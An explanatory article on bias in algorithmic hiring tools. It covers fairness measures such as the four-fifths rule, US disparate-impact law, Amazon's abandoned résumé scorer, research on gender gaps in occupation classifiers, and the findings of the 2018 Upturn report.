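# Bias in algorithmic hiring and employment decisions: the 2018 to 2019 reports and the evidence since

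## How hiring software works and how unfairness in it is measured

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, sort, test and choose job applicants and, increasingly, to manage existing employees. Job boards such as Monster.com made vacancies cheap to post in the 1990s, and online forms made it easy to apply. Employers who received more applications than they could read bought applicant tracking systems to store and sort them. Vendors have since added software that uses records of past applicants and staff to predict who will do well in a job or stay in it. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools for personnel work and reports an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting.

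Employers buy these tools mainly to save time and money. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report for the civil-rights technology group Upturn, put the typical US employer's time to fill a post at about six weeks and the cost at roughly $4,000. Vendors also promise fairness, arguing that a program applies one standard to everybody and can work without information on race or sex. Critics answer that a program trained on biased records will reproduce their bias. Which side is right may well vary from tool to tool, and finding out requires a way to measure fairness. The measures come partly from statistics and partly from US employment law, which forbids discrimination against a protected group, meaning people who share a trait such as race, sex, age or disability.

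### The hiring funnel

Hiring is usually a series of decisions. Rieke and Bogen describe it as a funnel of four stages (sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection), with fewer people remaining after each.

Sourcing is the search for applicants. Some sourcing software works on the advert itself. Textio, for example, predicts from the wording of a job description how quickly the post will fill and whether the text is likely to put off men or women. Other software decides who sees the advert. The employer targets the advert by choosing which users of a platform such as Facebook or Google are eligible to see it. The platform then delivers it by choosing which eligible users actually see it, based partly on the employer's bid and partly on its own prediction of who will click or apply. An employer can therefore target men and women alike and still reach mostly men, a difference known as delivery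 skew. Job boards also use matching systems. When an employer on ZipRecruiter gives an applicant a "thumbs up", the software looks for jobseekers with similar profiles and behaviour and prompts them to apply. The company told employers that this raised the share of applicants who earned a thumbs up from one in six to one in three. Part of that gain probably comes from showing the vacancy less often to everyone else.

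At the screening stage, employers narrow the pool with résumé parsers, questionnaires, chatbots that ask candidates basic questions, and short computer games meant to measure traits such as attention or appetite for risk. Interviewing software records candidates as they answer set questions on camera and scores their words, their voice or, in some products, their faces. The boundaries between stages are loose, and Fabris and colleagues class recorded interviews as screening because they usually come before any conversation with a person. At the selection stage, which covers the final choice and the offer, employers use software to run background checks and to estimate what salary a candidate will accept. These salary estimates can carry an existing pay gap into the next contract.

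Employers also use the same kinds of tools on existing staff, to monitor performance, forecast who will leave and help choose whom to dismiss. In a 2023 survey that Fabris and colleagues cite, 98% of 300 US personnel managers expected software to help them with lay-off decisions that year. These decisions in turn affect hiring, because many screening tools learn to predict length of service and performance ratings.

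As Rieke and Bogen observed, software in 2018 rarely made the decision to hire someone. It often automated rejections, however, and most of those came early in the funnel, where applicants were least likely to learn the reason. Small disparities also multiply across steps. If women pass each of three successive steps at 90% of the rate of men, they pass all three at 73% of the rate of men (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

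### How a predictive model is built

Suppose a call centre wants to hire staff who will stay. It first chooses a target variable, an outcome a computer can count, such as whether a person stayed for at least a year. It then collects training data, the files of past employees for whom this outcome is known. From each file it takes features, which are facts that would also be available for a new applicant, such as earlier jobs, test answers or the distance from home to work. A learning algorithm searches for the weighting of the features that best reproduces the target variable across the training data. The resulting formula, called the model, turns a new applicant's features into a score. The employer either sets a cut-off score or shows recruiters a ranked list.

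Group differences can enter at every step of this procedure, even if no one means harm. If the target is a supervisor's rating and supervisors rate men too generously, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will predict that men are better workers. If the firm has hired few people from some group, the training data contain few examples of them and the model is likely to make more mistakes about them. A feature can also be a proxy, which carries information about a protected trait without naming it. Rieke and Bogen report that one résumé-screening company's model used the name Jared and having played high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Deleting the columns for race and sex leaves such proxies in the data. Fabris and colleagues list vocal timbre as a proxy for sex, and names and languages as proxies for migration background.

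The lacrosse example is easy to condemn because the link to job performance is spurious. Rieke and Bogen also describe a harder case, in which an employer wanted workers to stay longer and found that distance from work was the best predictor of whether they would. Distance also correlated strongly with race, because of where people live in segregated cities. The link to length of service was real, and the employer stood to gain by using it, but doing so would have disproportionately harmed one group. Much of the law on hiring tests concerns when such a trade-off is acceptable.

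The score then goes to a person, who may give it too much weight, a tendency known as automation bias. A ranked list makes nearly equal candidates look clearly different.

### How employers treat applicants

Whether a hiring tool is an improvement depends on the process it replaces. The best evidence about that process comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name, and count the replies. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' reply rates, in percentage points.

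Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper adverts for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They chose the names most distinctive of white or Black families from Massachusetts birth records and assigned them to résumés at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. A white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap, because they raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

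Two decades later Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a large enough scale to compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 very large firms. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other details of the applications. The worst fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The contact rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for applicants whose school-leaving dates put them over 40.

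These figures serve as the human baseline, but they have limits. Both studies count invitations, not job offers. They test distinctive names, which many Black Americans do not have, and Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that some employers may not have noticed the names. The later experiment also did not test people alone, because the researchers applied through the firms' own web portals and, where a portal included a personality test, gave answers that would pass. Kline and colleagues found that gaps differed little between the outside companies whose systems ran the portals, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some firms discriminated more than others. This finding does not show how much software contributed to the average gap. Firms that called applicants back from a few central telephone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than firms where many local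 managers made the calls, which is consistent with the vendors' argument that standard procedures restrain individual prejudice.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; other statutes protect older and disabled workers. Courts recognise two ways of breaking it. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer calls Emily but not Lakisha on the same résumé. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but selects one protected group at a markedly lower rate. The Supreme Court read the ban on disparate impact into the Act in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A power company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs that had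 little to do with either. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the company. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

Most software cases concern disparate impact, since few vendors give a model race or sex as an input. The applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity; pointing to an unbalanced workforce is not enough. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning a different test or procedure that would serve the employer equally well and harm the group less. In the call centre example, the applicant would point to the racial difference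 in scores, and the employer would cite the value of lower staff turnover. The applicant could then try to show that a model without commuting distance would predict turnover about as well.

Each step is difficult for an applicant rejected by a program. Rieke and Bogen note that many never learn that software scored them, and without access to the tool, applicants can hardly measure its effects, let alone design a better one.

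In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to explain what counts as a defence. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with a disparate impact (testing specialists call it "adverse impact") is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validity is evidence that a test score is related to job performance. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes the three kinds that the EEOC accepts. Criterion validity is a correlation between scores and an outcome at work, such as sales. Content validity means that the test resembles the job, such as having a programmer write code in an interview. Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying trait that the job requires, such as leadership.

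Vendors can usually produce the correlation that criterion validity requires, because a machine learning algorithm's task is to find whatever correlates with the target variable. If the target is a biased performance rating, a test that predicts the bias is valid in this sense. Rieke and Bogen therefore argued that a correlation shows little about whether a model has learned to discriminate, and urged regulators to rethink what validation should mean.

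Federal policy has since changed direction. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that declares the Guidelines unconstitutional. The department's lawyers object mainly that liability for unequal results, without regard to likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. They would keep the three steps but change them in the employer's favour. A practice would need only a rational connection to a valid business purpose, and job requirements would count as job-related unless shown to be arbitrary. On that reading, a hiring score with any plausible link to the work would be hard to challenge. But the opinion does not amend Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stresses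 that people can still bring private lawsuits and claims under state law. The EEOC has also moved to rescind its part of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

### The four-fifths rule

How large must a disparity be before it matters? The Guidelines offer a rule of thumb. Take the selection rate of each group, which is the share of its applicants who pass a given step, and divide it by the rate of the group that does best:

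impact ratio of group g = selection rate of g ÷ highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign of disparate impact but does not prove a violation, and an employer can still be found in violation with a ratio above 0.8. The rule's simplicity has helped it spread beyond the courts. Vendors cite it when they describe their tests as fair, and New York City's mandatory audits use the same ratio.

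The four-fifths rule is unreliable when the numbers are small. If ten men and ten women apply for eight places and the employer draws names from a hat, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates will be 0.6 or lower unless the draw yields exactly four of each. This fair lottery would therefore fail the rule about 65% of the time. With a thousand men, a thousand women and 800 places, it would fail far less than once in a thousand draws.

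Conversely, a gap in a large sample can pass the four-fifths rule even when it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Black applicants in the experiment by Kline and colleagues had an impact ratio of 0.92, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, though chance could not plausibly account for the gap and only the names could have caused it. The ratio in the earlier study by Bertrand and Mullainathan was 0.67. The ratios differ partly because employers in the later study contacted far more applicants overall, and a gap of a given size is proportionally smaller when contact rates are high. If the later study's 2.1-point gap had been added to the earlier study's 6.45% callback rate for Black names, the ratio would have been 0.75, which fails the rule. Statisticians therefore like to add a significance test, which measures how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. Raghavan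 and colleagues report that legal scholars still disagree over how, or whether, to combine such tests with the rule.

### Measures that conflict

The impact ratio takes no account of who is qualified. Two other measures do.

The equal opportunity gap compares only the qualified members of each group:

equal opportunity gap = (share of qualified men selected) − (share of qualified women selected)

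A gap of zero means that a qualified woman has the same chance as a qualified man.

Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. A tool is calibrated across groups if, for every score s,

P(qualified | score s, man) = P(qualified | score s, woman)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A among people of whom B is true. If 70% of the men who score 8 turn out to be qualified, so do 70% of the women who score 8. The nearest idea in occupational psychology is the absence of what the American Psychological Association calls predictive bias, a systematic over- or under-prediction for some group. The association's principles for personnel tests, as Raghavan and colleagues report, ask testers to look for predictive bias but reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

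All three measures seem like reasonable definitions of "fair", but in general they cannot all be met at once. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified, and a tool selects only qualified people, 80% of them in each group. It selects 40 men and 24 women. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the selection rates are 40% and 24%, so the impact ratio is 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule. Calibration holds among the people selected, who are all qualified, but not among those rejected, where 10 of 60 men (17%) and 6 of 76 women (8%) are qualified.

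Making the tool more accurate does not fix its impact ratio. A perfect tool would select all 50 qualified men and all 30 qualified women. It would satisfy equal opportunity and calibration, but its impact ratio would still be 0.60 because that is the ratio of the two groups' qualification rates. Reaching 0.80 requires a tradeoff, as two possible repairs show.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Share of qualified men selected | Share of qualified women selected |
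|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 80% | 80% |
| Select more women | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| Select fewer men | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 60% | 80% |

Selecting 32 women requires taking every qualified woman and two unqualified women. Selecting fewer men means rejecting ten qualified men whom the tool had chosen. Either fix creates an equal opportunity gap of 20 points.

An employer who uses applicants' sex to make such a repair also risks a disparate treatment claim. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would have lost such a suit. Changing the features or the target variable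 for everyone before any results are in is generally legally safer than changing the results afterwards.

Equal opportunity is not always a better measure than the impact ratio, because it depends entirely on someone's judgment of which applicants are qualified. Suppose that 50 of the women could do the job, but biased ratings had marked 20 of them as unqualified. The tool still selects 24 women, which is 80% of the 30 labelled qualified, so the employer's records still show no gap with men. But the true rate for qualified women is 24 out of 50, or 48%, against 80% for men. The impact ratio, though crude, would have shown a disparity. Much of the disagreement about particular hiring tools is over whether a difference in measured qualifications is a real difference between applicants or a product of how they were measured.

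### Ways to gather evidence

The most direct evidence is outcome data, the record of who applied and who passed, broken down by group. It gives selection rates and impact ratios for the tool as employers actually use it. It does not show what caused a disparity, and it cannot by itself give a true equal opportunity gap, because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers and vendors rarely publish it. Federal data are a poor substitute because they cover workers, not applicants. Since 1966 larger US employers have filed a yearly count of their staff by sex, race and job category. In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending that requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

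Correspondence audits can prove causation, which outcome data alone cannot, and they are easy to adapt from people to programs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for the names, and asked for a yes or no on a telephone interview. Because the paired applications differ only in the name, this method detects disparate treatment but misses disparities that arise through proxies, such as home address. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned addresses as well as names, and found that an address in a richer or whiter neighbourhood brought more callbacks. Real Black and white applicants do not have randomly assigned addresses, so that preference would widen the disparity between them, but a comparison of names does not measure this effect.

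Job adverts involve no applicant to imitate, so researchers test them in pairs. They buy two adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, vary the job or the picture, and compare who the platform shows each one to. Because the targeting is identical, it can't explain a difference in who sees the adverts, though differences in how users respond to them might.

Outsiders who have no access to a tool can still review the documents its maker has published. Raghavan and colleagues used document review in 2019, when they narrowed a list of 322 recruitment companies to 18 vendors of algorithmic tests and went through every page, white paper and webinar on the vendors' websites. This method can establish what vendors claim and which questions they leave unanswered, but not whether the products work. A vendor may well do more or less than its website describes.

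Field experiments come closest to settling whether software selects applicants better than recruiters do. An employer randomly assigns real applicants to software or recruiters, or has both assess the same applicants, then tracks who gets an interview, who gets an offer and, ideally, how the new hires perform. These experiments require an employer willing to randomize how it treats some applicants and share the results with researchers.

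## Amazon's résumé-scoring experiment and how a model learns past bias

In 2014 Amazon began building software to automate its search for job candidates. A team at its Edinburgh engineering hub, which grew to about a dozen people, wrote programs that rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Reuters made the story public on 10 October 2018 in Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

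### What the software did

One person who knew the project told Dastin that the company wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the five people to hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned how much weight to give some 50,000 terms that appeared in these résumés. As one would expect, they gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as programming in particular languages, because a term on nearly every résumé can't separate one applicant from another. But this left the ranking to depend on less relevant words.

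The word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", lowered a résumé's rating. So did a degree from either of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the models could still have sorted candidates in some other discriminatory way. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

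In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018), published two days after the Reuters story, Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that Amazon stopped using the program when it became clear that engineers could not fix the discrimination. But Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random. The tool was neither good at picking engineers nor fair to women, so Amazon never had to choose between the two.

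### How far the evidence goes

The Reuters account relies on five anonymous sources, and some details, including the favoured verbs, come from only one of them. There are no published data behind it, so the size of the penalty on "women's" is unknown. It could have been a fraction of a star or several, and nobody outside the company can calculate an impact ratio.

It is also unclear whether the tool affected anyone's chances of being hired. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" and did not elaborate. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but never relied solely on its rankings. Both statements could be true if Amazon meant "evaluate" narrowly. Automation bias may still have led recruiters to give the ratings some weight.

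Amazon continued to pursue the idea. In 2018 it was still using a much reduced version of the engine for tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022), published by the recruitment trade site ERE, described a leaked memo about a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation, which Amazon had started years earlier. Amazon's website describes software that analyses the résumés of interns and new graduates and suggests suitable roles to recruiters.

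### How past decisions become a score

An invented example shows how a penalty like Amazon's can arise without anyone intending it. An employer has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 160 of the 800 men (20%) and 20 of the 200 women (10%). Assume that the men and women were equally qualified and that the recruiters preferred men. The employer trains a model on these records to predict which applicants its recruiters would hire. The labels in the training data are biased, because at the men's rate the recruiters would have hired 40 women instead of 20.

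To be fair, the employer deletes the column that records sex. But 40 of the women's résumés contain the word "women's", and the recruiters hired 4 of those 40. No man's résumé contains it. The model finds this pattern:

| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "women's" | 40 women | 4 | 10% |
| Does not contain "women's" | 800 men and 160 women | 176 | 18.3% |

The model gives résumés with the word "women's" a lower score because that fits the records better. Yet the recruiters ignored the word, hiring 10% of the women who used it and 10% of the women who did not (16 of 160). If the data had included each applicant's sex, the model would have attributed the whole difference to sex and given the word no weight. Deleting the sex column created the penalty on "women's" because the word became a proxy for sex.

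Deletion helps a little. With this word as the only feature, the average score is 18.3% for men and 16.7% for women, a far smaller gap than the original ten points. But the other 160 women avoid the penalty only because no other feature in the model distinguishes them from men. Each added proxy, such as a women's college or a women's sport, restores more of the original gap, and a model with 50,000 terms has many such proxies. Goodman lists similar proxies for race, including postcodes, languages and membership of a Black student union.

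Now suppose the engineers find the problem and delete "women's" too, as Amazon did. The verb "executed" appears on 400 of the men's résumés and 40 of the women's, and again the recruiters ignored it. They hired 84 of the 440 applicants who used the verb (19.1%) and 96 of the 560 who did not (17.1%), so the model gives the verb a small bonus. If the employer interviews only the 440 applicants with the highest scores, that bonus is enough for it to interview 50% of the men and 20% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.40. An engineer could easily miss "executed", even one who would have spotted the name Jared in Rieke and Bogen's example.

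Collecting more records would not help if the recruiters' preference stayed the same, because the model would only estimate the biased hire rates more precisely. Testing the model against those same decisions would not reveal the problem either.

One repair is to include the sex column during training, then enter the same value for everyone when scoring new applicants. In this example, the model would give neither word any weight, and every applicant would get the same score. This works only if the recruiters treated all women alike. If they had particularly disliked applicants who belonged to women's groups, the model would still penalize the word itself. An employer would also need data on applicants' sex and might have to defend using that data in court.

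If the recruiters in the example had hired 20% of the women, as they did of the men, the hire rate would have been 20% with or without the word "women's", and the model would have learned no penalty even though four-fifths of the applicants were men. A mostly male pool therefore cannot by itself explain a penalty when the target variable is the recruiters' decision. It can if the software is designed to find people who resemble existing staff, which is how Goodman understood Amazon's tool. Dastin's article does not specify the target variable, so it is impossible to know how much of the bias came from Amazon's past decisions and how much from the shortage of women.

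### Bias in Bios

Researchers cannot examine Amazon's models, but they can study how models learn bias by training them on public text. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 28 occupations. The largest was professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the smallest was rapper, with 1,406. They inferred each person's sex from the pronouns. They then removed the sentence that named the occupation and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest of the biography. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find surgeons online to approach about a vacancy.

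The researchers compared three types of classifier. The simplest used only the list of words in a biography. The second averaged the biography's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The third was a neural network that processed the words in order. For each occupation, the researchers measured the equal opportunity gap, here the difference between the shares of women and men in that occupation whom the classifier correctly identified.

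The word-list classifier identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. This made an existing imbalance worse:

women's share of surgeons found = (w × r_w) ÷ (w × r_w + (1 − w) × r_m)

where w is women's share of all surgeons in the test data, and r_w and r_m are the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier identifies. With w = 0.146, r_w = 0.545 and r_m = 0.71, the result is 0.116. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those a recruiter would have found. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved the general rule: when a group is a minority in an occupation and the classifier identifies a smaller share of its members, the group becomes an even smaller minority among the people correctly found. They call this compounding imbalance.

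The classifiers tended to miss women in occupations dominated by men, such as surgery, and men in occupations dominated by women. For the three classifiers, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in identification rates (women's minus men's) was between 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. If employers drew each new pool of surgeons from those the classifier had found in the last one, and the two identification rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 9.2% after a second round and 7.2% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap change with the share of women, and the imbalance kept growing.

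The occupation labels in this experiment came from the biographies themselves, not from biased recruiters. The gap arose because a person's sex helps predict their occupation. When 85% of surgeons are men, a male pronoun makes "surgeon" a better guess, so a classifier is less likely to identify a female surgeon correctly. To isolate this effect, the researchers removed first names and swapped the pronouns. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier.

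"Bias in Bios" also tested classifiers trained on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps between men and women narrowed. But some gaps remained very large, and their correlation with women's share of the occupation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. Other classifiers could still predict a person's sex from the remaining text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, in a sample where chance would give 50%. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most informative words for that prediction. Without the pronouns, the neural network occupation classifier gave the word "women" more weight in every occupation, as the invented model did after the employer deleted the sex column.

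Proxies for sex may not explain all of the remaining gap. Men and women may specialise in different branches of an occupation, in which case their biographies would differ for work-related reasons. Predicting how well someone would do in their next job is also a different task from identifying their present one. The findings do seem to apply at least partly to résumés. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from IT firms and found that they contained a significant amount of information about sex. Deleting the words that most revealed sex removed much of this information, but beyond a certain point, further deletions made the screening algorithm perform worse.

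### Attempts to close the gap

Because deleting words has limits, several researchers have tried changing how the classifier learns. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) penalised a classifier during training whenever its estimate of the correct occupation varied with the embedding of the person's name. Names carry information about both sex and race, so the method needs no record of either. It reduced the gaps by sex and by race with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

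Closing the gap between men and women can still leave unequal treatment among women. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model to estimate how typically feminine or masculine a biography's wording was. They then eliminated the equal opportunity gap by giving men and women different cut-off scores. In male-dominated occupations, the classifier still tended to favour women whose biographies used more masculine language. Separate cut-offs cannot change this because they don't change how the women rank against each other. Training the classifier to hide a person's sex weakened the preference for masculine wording, but left a larger gap between men and women than the alternatives tested on the same kinds of text data. Some of the preference may have been legitimate, since some gendered words describe the work. When Cheng and colleagues counted only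 words irrelevant to the occupation, the pattern weakened, and for BERT, the most advanced language model they tested, it was close to zero.

BERT and its successors learn from a vast body of general text before anyone trains them for a particular task, so bias could enter at either stage. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested one of these models, RoBERTa, on the biographies with the pronouns removed. Reducing the stereotypes it had learned from general text hardly changed the gaps between men and women, and it remained 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was a man. The 2019 word-list classifier, which had access to the pronouns, had the same ratio. Most of the variation in the gaps across occupations followed the share of women in each occupation's training biographies. Yet balancing the numbers of men and women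 in each occupation barely helped either. Steed and colleagues suggest that this is because the sentences in a balanced sample still contain the same associations between words.

A more recent approach is to find and remove the proxies inside the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues tested this on a deliberately extreme case, a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. In a balanced test, its answers matched people's sex 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. They split the model's internal activity into features that a person could interpret, examined the 67 that most affected its answers, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The answers then matched sex 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and profession 88.5% of the time. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large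 Language Models* (2026) reports similar results with a newer way of selecting features. These are the most encouraging results on the dataset, but the 2024 test involved only two occupations and a very small language model, and someone had to judge each feature by hand.

Larger models can identify occupations without training on the biographies, but their accuracy also differs between men and women. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1, a language model released by Meta in 2024, which correctly identified the occupations of 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men. Within occupations, the typical gap between the sexes was 28.5 percentage points, by a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps. Four existing methods for reducing bias left the gap between 25.9 and 30.4 points, and the paper's own method produced a smaller gap than any of them. The tests used a reduced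 version of the dataset, so the figures for some occupations may be based on few people.

Bias may also compound when models learn from text that other models have written. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written. When each new biography began with the opening words of a real one, an index of the equal opportunity gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the index rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. The narrower gap was hardly an improvement, because by then the model's accuracy at predicting occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%.

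## What the reports of 2018 and 2019 found

Amazon's tool was an internal experiment that the company abandoned. Two months after the Reuters story, on 10 December 2018, Upturn published "Help Wanted", Rieke and Bogen's review of the products that other employers could buy. They attended industry conferences, studied the products' interfaces, and read the vendors' technical documents, marketing material and public statements. They had no access to the models or to any employer's records of who had applied and who had passed, so they could not calculate selection rates. They could establish what each tool predicted and from what data, and they used this to reason about who might lose out.

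Rieke and Bogen concluded that predictive hiring tools will be biased "by default" unless someone takes active steps to prevent it, since nearly all the data employers hold about their workers reflect earlier unequal treatment. They also thought that some tools, with enough oversight, might do better than the recruiters they replace.

### The products at each stage

The reports' most favourable assessment was of Textio, which scores the wording of job adverts, because it does not judge individual people. As an employer edits a draft, Textio updates a score from 0 to 100 and a separate "gender tone" meter. Even if its predictions are imperfect, it prompts the employer to think about who might be put off. Better wording may also help later in the hiring process, since some screening tools base their criteria on the job description.

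Entelo searched professional profiles, résumé databases and social media for people who had not applied. It used signs such as a recently updated profile or lay-offs at the person's current firm to predict who was ready to change jobs. It also scored "company fit", partly by whether someone had worked at firms of a similar size or in the same industry, which could disadvantage able people who had never had the chance to work at such firms. Entelo also used clubs, colleges and honour societies to guess who was a woman, a veteran or a person of colour. Employers could use these labels to search for people but not to exclude them. Another feature guessed which skills a candidate had left off a profile, on the theory that women and minority candidates list their skills differently. Rieke and Bogen liked the idea but could not tell from the company's statements whether it worked.

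At the screening stage, the chatbot Mya asked applicants basic questions, following a fixed decision tree, and could discourage people from applying if they did not meet the employer's requirements. Another tool, Ideal, graded résumés from A to D using the employer's past screening and hiring decisions. Its target variable was therefore much like the one in the invented example of the word "women's" and carried the same risk. Recruiters could mark whether they agreed with a grade, but that feedback may well have come from the people whose earlier decisions caused the problem.

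Koru used a survey to score applicants on traits such as "grit" and "rigor". It first gave the survey to an employer's current staff and compared their answers with their reviews, promotions or sales. The traits that best separated high from low performers became a "fingerprint" for the job, and each applicant received a percentage score for how well they matched it. The company said it had checked its tests for adverse impact on women and minority candidates but published neither its method nor its results.

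### How recommendations narrow the choice

Job boards such as ZipRecruiter are recommender systems, which predict what each user will want and show it first. They commonly combine content-based filtering, which shows people more of what they have already clicked on, with collaborative filtering, which shows them what similar people have clicked on. On ZipRecruiter, two jobseekers count as more alike if they have applied for many of the same jobs. If an employer's thumbs up for one of them leads the other to apply, the site labels the second application a "great match", so the employer's opinion of the first applicant influences how the site presents the second.

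Both methods can hide suitable jobs. Suppose a woman is qualified for management but doubts it and clicks mostly on junior posts. Content-based filtering treats her doubt as a preference and shows her fewer management posts. Collaborative filtering can do this even if she clicks on management posts all the time. If women with similar histories tend to click on junior posts, the system may show her fewer management posts than it shows a comparable man.

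In an invented example, a job board starts by showing a woman equal numbers of management and junior posts. She always clicks on 40% of the management posts she sees and 60% of the junior ones. Each week the board adjusts the mix to match her clicks from the week before. The share of management posts falls from 50% in the first week to 40% in the second, 31% in the third and 23% in the fourth. It keeps falling because the board counts her clicks without allowing for how many posts of each type it showed her. If the board used her click rates instead, the share would fall to 40% and stay there.

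Recruiters' searches can produce the same loop. If a recruiter mostly clicks on the profiles of male software engineers, the system may show more men to that recruiter and to others filling similar jobs. Men may then see more of those vacancies too. Rieke and Bogen inferred these loops from how recommender systems generally work. They did not observe one on a job board and had no estimate of the effect's size.

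### Rejections, rankings and validity

Employers could set a cut-off score to reject candidates automatically in both the game-based tests sold by Pymetrics and the recorded interviews sold by HireVue. Matching software can have nearly the same effect by placing someone several pages down a list. It is unclear whether people who never learn of a vacancy count as "applicants" under the federal record-keeping rules that help regulators look for disparate impact. If they do not, the selection rates leave them out, and a tool that kept most women from learning of a job could still have an impact ratio of 1 among those who applied.

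Rankings can create a disparity that the pass rates do not show. Suppose Black and white candidates pass a test at the same rate, but the Black candidates who pass have slightly lower scores on average. If recruiters start at the top of the list and stop once they have enough people to interview, white candidates will get more of the interviews, even if the difference in scores is too small to predict job performance. Rieke and Bogen said that too little was known about how often recruiters behave this way.

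They had doubts about using correlation as evidence of validity, partly because of the quality of the performance data. They cited a McKinsey survey in which only 14% of executives believed they could identify their company's high and low performers.

The report made four recommendations:

- Vendors and employers should disclose much more about their tools and allow independent audits.
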